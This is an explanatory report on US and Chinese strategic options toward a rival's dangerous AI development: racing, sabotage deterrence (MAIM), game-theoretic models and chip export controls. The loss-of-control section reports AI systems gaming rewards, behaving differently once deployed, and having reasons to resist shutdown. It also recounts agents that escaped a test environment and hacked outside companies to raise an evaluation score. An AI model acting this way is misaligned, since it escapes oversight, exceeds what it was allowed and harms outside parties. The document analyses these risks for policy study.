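# How one or two states can respond to a rival's dangerous AI development

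## The situation two rival states face and the choices open to them

Governments and scholars have begun to ask how a state should respond when it believes a rival is building dangerously powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The question mainly concerns the United States and China, whose companies develop the most capable systems. Most of the discussion is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks of economic or military value, and *superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all of those tasks.

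Writers define AGI differently. The research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) and let each contributor define the term. Most definitions included human-level performance at a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. People can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved considerably earlier, and a few writers hold that AGI is already here.

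The transition from AGI to superintelligence might be quick. AI systems able to do AI research without human help could build their successors, which would build better ones in turn, a process some writers call intelligence recursion. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. The pace matters because a fast transition might not give a lagging state the time to adapt that a slow one would.

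### How one state's project can endanger another

The most obvious danger is that the rival builds superintelligence. This might give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Between nuclear powers, this would probably require a way around the other side's deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defense that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, thinks decoys, randomization and other countermeasures would defeat such schemes. Whether a lead would last is also disputed. But a state can fear domination by its rival without being sure it would happen.

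A rival can also endanger other states through *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Developers train many systems by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system may also behave well in training for reasons its developers do not know, then act differently once in use. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal while off. A superintelligent system might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running, and borders would offer other states little protection. A milder incident came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to raise their own score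 on an evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. This fell far short of full loss of control, because OpenAI could still pause its own training afterwards.

The remaining danger is war, which could break out even if no one finishes a superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to overtake it may launch a *preventive attack* to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Competition could also push both militaries to automate decisions, leaving less time for thought in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government might conclude that it would win. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Karl Mueller, another contributor to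 Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Fear of a disarming first strike may drive a government to act even if such a strike is technically impossible.

These dangers call for different responses. A state that fears domination has reason to hurry, while the risk of losing control is a reason for everybody to slow down. That risk also gives each state an interest in its rival's competence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A state that fears war has reason to reassure its rival, or at least to avoid moves that look like a bid for supremacy. A government that ranks domination as the worst outcome may knowingly accept a sizable risk of losing control, reasoning that a rival would otherwise take the same gamble and win.

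### Six options

Advocates have put forward six broad responses. The table gives each in its simplest form, along with what it requires of the other side.

| Option | What the state does | What it needs from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead | Builds faster, and may hinder the rival, for instance by restricting chip exports | Nothing |
| Threaten sabotage | Warns that it will disable a rival project that seeks sole control of superintelligence | No agreement, but the rival must believe the threat |
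| Hold back alone | Slows or stops its own development | Nothing at the start; the benefit depends heavily on what the rival then does |
| Promise not to exploit a lead | Goes on building, but binds itself not to use a lead to dominate | No agreement, but the rival must believe the promise |
| Make a two-country deal | Accepts limits in return for limits on the rival | Consent, and continued compliance |
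| Prepare to withstand | Strengthens its networks, infrastructure and forces against whatever the rival builds | Nothing |

Only the deal strictly needs the rival's cooperation. The other five are *unilateral responses*, steps that one state can take without any agreement. A *bilateral response* is a step that two states take by agreement or by matching each other's conduct, so holding back alone can become a bilateral response if the rival also holds back. Threats and promises don't fit neatly into either category. A state can threaten sabotage or make a promise by itself, but these deter or reassure the rival only if the rival believes them.

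A government can also combine options. It might harden its power grid while negotiating, or build a lead and then offer guarantees about how it will use that lead. But it cannot race at full speed and hold back at the same time, and game theory has been most useful for analyzing the choice between the two.

### Three games

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be very bad for both states. In the tables below, 4 marks a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, with A's ranking listed first. The numbers show only the order of preference, so an outcome ranked 4 need not be twice as good as one ranked 2.

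In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each state most wants to race while the other restrains itself, and least wants the reverse.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is a mutual race, even though both states prefer mutual restraint. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, so the result does not depend on distrust, and a mere promise to hold back would not change it.

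Repeating the game can change the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the RAND researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, and the players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash observed that if play has no fixed end, it can be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect ever after. The threat of future punishment gives both sides a reason to cooperate. That threat is weaker if winning a race to superintelligence would permanently decide the outcome, since the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner.

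The relevant coordination game is the stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now each state's first choice, and it is an equilibrium. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects the other to race does better by racing too. In this game, states therefore hold back if they trust each other and race if they do not. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the example of a group hunt to show how fragile cooperation can be. A hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to desert himself. Inspection is valuable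 in this game because each side will hold back if it can see the other doing so.

In **chicken**, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both, worse even than restraint while the other races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither state picks its move at random. In each, one state races and the other gives way. Each state would like to be the one that races, so each tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Jervis connects this with the logic of deterrence, in which a state may commit itself publicly or even feign irrationality. The game predicts brinkmanship, with disaster if both states commit themselves and neither yields.

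The three games are more alike than their predictions suggest. Swapping the top two ranks in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual restraint beats racing alone, produces the stag hunt. Swapping the bottom two, so that a mutual race is worse than being left behind, produces chicken. Beliefs about AI can cause either swap. A government that expects to lose control of any superintelligence it builds has little reason to want to race alone, and one that expects a mutual race to end in catastrophe may prefer being left behind. Much of the disagreement over what states should do is about these rankings, and formal models of the race are attempts to settle it with explicit probabilities and payoffs.

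The two states may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose A ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in the stag hunt. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but because it knows A will race, it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such asymmetric cases as a variety of prisoner's dilemma, because both states end up worse off than if both had held back. B may therefore also race if it wrongly believes that A will race whatever B does.

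Analysts can reach the wrong answer by leaving out one combination of the two states' choices. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended building, but did not consider the case in which neither built.

### The security dilemma

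The games take each state's preferences as given, but Jervis also asked how states that want only to keep what they have come to threaten one another. In his *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

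The severity of the dilemma depends largely on what a state would lose if it restrained itself and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb argued that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. People now disagree in the same way about superintelligence, which, unlike the hydrogen bomb, has not yet been built.

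Jervis lists several changes that make mutual restraint more likely, and the six options differ in which of these changes they attempt. Preparing to withstand a rival's AI reduces a state's losses if the rival cheats. A promise not to exploit a lead is meant to reduce the rival's losses in the same way. Threats of sabotage reduce what a state can gain by racing alone, while a deal with *verification*, or ways of checking that the other side is keeping to a limit, raises each side's confidence in the other. Holding back alone may also raise the rival's confidence, but it exposes the state that does it. Staying ahead is the option most likely to worsen the dilemma, because the leader's safety depends on an advantage that the rival has good reason to fear. Even defensive preparation can worsen it if it gives a state a secure base from which to exploit others.

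Statesmen who overlook the dilemma tend to read a rival's alarm as proof of bad intent. When the US Senate considered the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should recall the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they conciliated Hitler because they thought Germany was insecure and were anxious not to provoke it.

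American policymakers could wrongly assume that China is racing toward superintelligence, or wrongly assume that it is not. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, citing Beijing's public conduct and the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear programs. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke one, and note that much of the lobbying for that view comes from the technology industry. Public conduct is rather weak evidence about a program that a government would have strong reasons to hide, but policymakers would be ignoring that evidence if they simply assumed a race.

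### The United States and China in December 2026

American companies lead by roughly half a year on most estimates. The research group Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, in CAISI (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates by beating leading American models in a test of front-end coding, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. It did worse in the joint British and American tests of UK AISI / CAISI (2026), where it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. How large the gap seems also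 depends on how it is measured. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the performance gap as around 3 percent, which sounds far smaller than a lag of several months. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever the laboratories have not released.

The gap may now be widening. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese developers' use of overseas data centers, and American companies tightened their defenses against *distillation*, training one model on another's output. Moonshot expects to go twelve months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the lag could be as long as nine months.

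It is misleading to speak too simply of what "the United States" or "China" chooses, because private companies build the leading models and some of the measures that now constrain Chinese developers are corporate decisions. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the US government and American AI companies clamping down. The interests of the government and the companies do not always match. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed only at staying ahead.

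The companies are also racing one another. Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing alone. A government could in principle solve that problem at home by restricting all its companies at once. The US government would face opposition from heavy financial interests, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, and the objection that its rules would not bind Chinese companies.

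## Staying ahead of the rival

A state that fears a rival's AI project can try to build the technology first and slow the rival down in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes this strategy, defines a state as racing if its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else does. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and looks for ways to hold back its competitors. Much of what people call an AI race is milder. A government may want its companies to sell more software, or its army to adopt AI sooner, without trying to reach AGI first.

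### The case for a lead

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its holder a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state that comes second will stay independent only if the winner allows it. Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese victory could make totalitarian rule permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman recount in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

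A lead could also give a state time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a state that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work on controlling its systems. A state level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped to do this. Supporters add that safety researchers need the most capable systems to study, since findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

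The leading state might then set the terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use its strength to establish an international safety regime, which a careful state would presumably design better than a reckless one. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm it without intolerable harm.

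Some supporters of staying ahead think the alternatives are worse. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a summer 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that American power did far more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most American allies went without the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, while four more countries acquired it despite the treaty. This history is a poor guide to dealing with a rival, because China will not accept American protection as a substitute for its own AI. The article is more persuasive on cybersecurity. Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and a state under constant attack can hardly give up its best defensive tools.

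Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a state's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage, and some other state is already racing or likely to start. The last two are distinct, because a Chinese superintelligence might be a grave threat to the United States even if China is making no special effort to build one.

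### The American position since 2024

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet changed policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

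The Trump administration adopted the language of racing in July 2025, when it put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called an American victory imperative. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States would go on leading China. That November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" (BIS 2026). Officials now use that phrase for advanced AI in general, so it is not evidence of a government project to build superintelligence in the stricter sense.

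American policy has been less single-minded about staying ahead than American rhetoric. Over the summer of 2026, Trump moved away from a hands-off approach and began limiting the release of powerful models because they could help hackers. His administration has also loosened some of its limits on chip sales to China.

### Shortening the period of ambiguity

In her essay (Kreps et al.), the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to develop AGI quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so reaching AGI sooner would leave them less time to misjudge one another. She compares this time to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.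 The uncertainty may be worse with AI, because much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters.

Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to simulate the economic effects of sanctions or to estimate whether a blockade would escalate a crisis. Rivals that ran comparable simulations might agree on the likely consequences of a move, even if they disagreed about who was in the right.

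Her argument assumes that governments can observe signs of one another's progress, such as test results and the scale of training runs. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, but concedes that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that conceals it. This is a serious problem because a state trying to win has a strong reason to hide how close it is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote an opposing essay in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners.

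Kreps's argument also depends on her 2025 estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, less of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and there is less time to arrange the openness her argument requires. Even if she is right, her argument supports fast progress that everybody can watch rather than a lead for one country.

### Slowing the rival with chip controls

The other half of the strategy is to restrict the rival's supply of specialized chips. Developers need large numbers of them to train and run a frontier model, and American companies design many of the best. Controls could matter even if a rival steals a finished model, because it would still need chips to run it. Brundage expects states just behind the United States to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI systems.

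The Bureau of Industry and Security has expanded these controls since October 2022, though not steadily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made to comply with earlier limits, but relented three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

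The US made a larger concession in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licenses to sell China the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips though not its best. Officials would instead consider each application on its merits. By May they had approved sales of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and its competitor AMD had requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

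Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China although it still had approvals, so the company's decision now restricts China more tightly than the government's licensing does.

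Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent chips it could not legally buy, as long as they were in a data center in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. Anyone sending covered chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the bureau's measure of chip power, or roughly 750 H200s. Data centers that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing the work among several sites. The rule also applies if a data center's use changes later, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

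The same rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule exempts many sales to American-owned companies in those countries and formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

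The best-known case of suspected evasion concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators are examining whether it diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. These reports suggest that evasion could be large, but do not establish its actual scale. Counting all overseas rental as evasion would also be misleading. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's current claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

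The effect of the controls on Chinese AI is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found could mean that the controls have kept China from catching up or that they have made little difference. The companies' own plans are better evidence. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that access to chips constrains it. But this is a forecast, and the rule that might test it is only weeks old. Any effect may also fade as China builds up its own chip industry.

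### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and ask what else follows from them. Racers assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its capabilities would have to jump too quickly for other states to keep pace or intervene, and the first state would need a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. Racers also assume that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would not race the United States to build it.

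**War.** A government that accepts these assumptions will see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, and might attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid an attack. China might not realize what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would leave traces in energy use and supply chains. China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave any margin for safety. Export controls could increase the risk of an attack, because a state that cannot keep pace has more reason to disrupt the leader.

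They dismiss the first of these possibilities too quickly. The United States might race in the hope of finishing before China grasps the stakes. But this would be difficult for a government that publicly says whoever wins AI wins.

If a state loses control of an AI system that can overpower any military on Earth, it is as exposed as everyone else. The rapid jump in capability that the strategy of staying ahead assumes would make this more likely, because methods that control one generation of AI may not work on a far more capable successor, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing researchers away from safety.

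**Concentrated power at home.** The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over other states. A president, a company or a group of security officials could seize power far more easily than before, and a secret, hurried project would allow little public oversight. This risk complicates the argument that the United States should win for the sake of democracy.

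Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might still choose to race. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build one, because that carries the lower risk.

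The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy at home, either of which could reverse the answer. It also holds the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fixed. If an agreement could bring that chance below 10 percent, restraint would be better even with these numbers. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether an enforceable agreement is available, and evidence that racing is dangerous doesn't show that one is. Katzke and Futerman think one is available because they regard the race as a coordination game.

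Their argument is also weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage. Such a person has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear that racing will cause a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add to the list of dangers and point out that solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of them. A perfectly obedient AGI could still help a dictator, provoke a war or disrupt society faster than institutions could adapt. People might also gradually hand over power to such systems, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors. Governments would need laws and treaties to deal with these dangers, and they cannot speed up legislation and diplomacy as they might speed up research.

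They also put rough numbers on the choice. In what they take to be the racers' own view, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They lower the mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if a dominant strategy must do better than restraint whatever the rival does. On their revised numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on two further claims, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

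### Whether China is racing

If China is not racing, the United States has much less reason to hurry. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Chinese public statements and the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources, and found no support for the idea that China was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

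Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that neither country was yet in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, and researchers still moved between countries. Many frontier models were also *open-weight*, meaning that anyone could download them, and a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would be unlikely to let its companies release their best models this way.

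These signs are suggestive but not conclusive. A company that is behind may publish its models to attract users, and its government could stop the practice once the company caught up. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The demand for H200s is ambiguous because a company might want hundreds of thousands of chips either to train a frontier model or to serve its existing customers.

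Chinese companies are clearly trying to match American ones, but there is much less evidence that Beijing is directing them toward superintelligence in the hope of dominating other states. If it is not, an American crash program would gain little, because the United States already leads, and might persuade Beijing to start one. Since Beijing could be hiding such a program, Washington has reason to spend more on gathering intelligence about China's AI work before it spends more on speeding up American development.

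### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

American companies have led for years, so their record is a partial test of Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives room for safety work. Up to 2025, that record was not encouraging. Brundage reported that external testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model before release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributed part of the change to more mature testing and part to competition. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs.

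OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents hacked other companies, which shows that a leading developer can slow down. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and Aschenbrenner's plan requires developers to slow down before one happens.

A national lead is also different from a company's lead. The United States may be seven months ahead of China while its leading developers are only weeks ahead of one another. A company that stopped for seven months would be level with China, but it would have lost its place to its American competitors. Only the government could make all of them stop together, but Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The administration did limit model releases in 2026, which shows some willingness to intervene, though its stated concern was hacking.

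Racing also uses up some of the time a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that a race doubles the pace of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. If a race compressed four years of development into two, a leader that spent a seven-month lead entirely on safety would still have 17 months less than if nobody had raced. It could make up the difference by assigning more people and AI systems to safety, but competition pushes it to assign them to capabilities instead.

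Finally, if the United States paused for seven months while China continued, it would lose the lead that was meant to protect it from coercion. A government that feared Chinese dominance enough to race would find such a pause hard to accept, especially if it could not tell how close China was.

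## Deterring the rival by threatening to sabotage its project

A state that races toward superintelligence gives its rival a reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that states would sabotage any rival project that sought sole control of superintelligence. Governments that expected sabotage might never start such a project. The proposal's name, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

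Under MAIM, both countries could continue building more capable AI systems, as long as neither tried to leave the other far behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to stay competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

### How the threat would work

A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival might use it to dominate the state or might lose control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a rival that kept control to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Promising to use the superintelligence peacefully would do little to ease this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

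The danger comes from the gap between the two countries' capabilities, so a lead of a few months may be tolerable while progress is steady. But an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their own successors, could turn that lead into an enormous advantage before the rival could catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore argue that recursion is the activity states should most want to deter.

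They arrange the possible responses on an *escalation ladder*, from mild and secret to destructive and open. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of the project, overt cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centers. At the top are broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs give the rival a chance to stop before the damage becomes severe and let the attacking state find out whether a limited step is enough.

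The threat depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather spend on the race.

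Several conditions would make the arrangement more stable. Each government should know what the other will not tolerate and how it is likely to respond. Companies should build data centers in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war. Inspections or other forms of transparency would reduce the risk that a government attacks because of a false alarm. Neither side should fortify its projects so heavily that the other can no longer sabotage them.

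The last condition is strange for a government to accept because it means leaving some of the country's most valuable technology open to attack. It also conflicts with the security needed to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, since a government would have to keep criminals out of its laboratories without shutting out Chinese intelligence. Delaney accepts this consequence in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

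### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because any of them could sabotage a rival's bid for dominance and would have good reason to. It also claimed that governments should strengthen MAIM and make it more predictable. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents made the first claim more cautiously, writing that "we expect it will become the default regime".

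Either claim could be true without the other. States might be willing to attack one another's AI projects, but that would be no reason to welcome MAIM if the attacks led to a world war. Or governments might have no plans for such attacks now, but be safer if they made some.

So far there is little public evidence for the forecast. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, writes that most reports on official Chinese opinion describe experts who see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little prompting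 to study a rival's data centers and prepare attacks on them. This is plausible, but such preparations would be secret, and a secret plan does not deter anyone. Even if they are right, the deterrent may not exist yet.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
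|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | Rival projects that remain visible and vulnerable |
| Measure of success | No nuclear war | No such bid for some years, while states build a more verifiable arrangement |

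*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case into a formula. Let *V* be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *I* the cost of striking. The state is indifferent between attacking and waiting when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, which gives *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

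It attacks only if it would gain more than this. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. The gain must exceed about 12 if the attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and 910 if the chance is 10 percent. Well-protected nuclear weapons therefore keep the peace by making a first strike pointless, so a state can safely wait.

In the same paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is not safe. A state that loses the race cannot retaliate against a winner that dominates it in every domain, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. MAIM is meant to replace the missing threat of retaliation with a threat to sabotage the rival's project earlier, while the lagging state still can.

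Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that threatening sabotage can deter a rival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive, and its retaliation will almost certainly get through. The weapons do nothing unless somebody launches them, and both sides understand all of this. They argue that most of these features are either absent or doubtful in the case of AI.

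Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features are irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state that sabotages a project is not responding to an attack, so it does not matter whether its forces could survive one. The rival also does not need to know who was responsible, since a project that is likely to fail is a poor investment whoever causes the failure.

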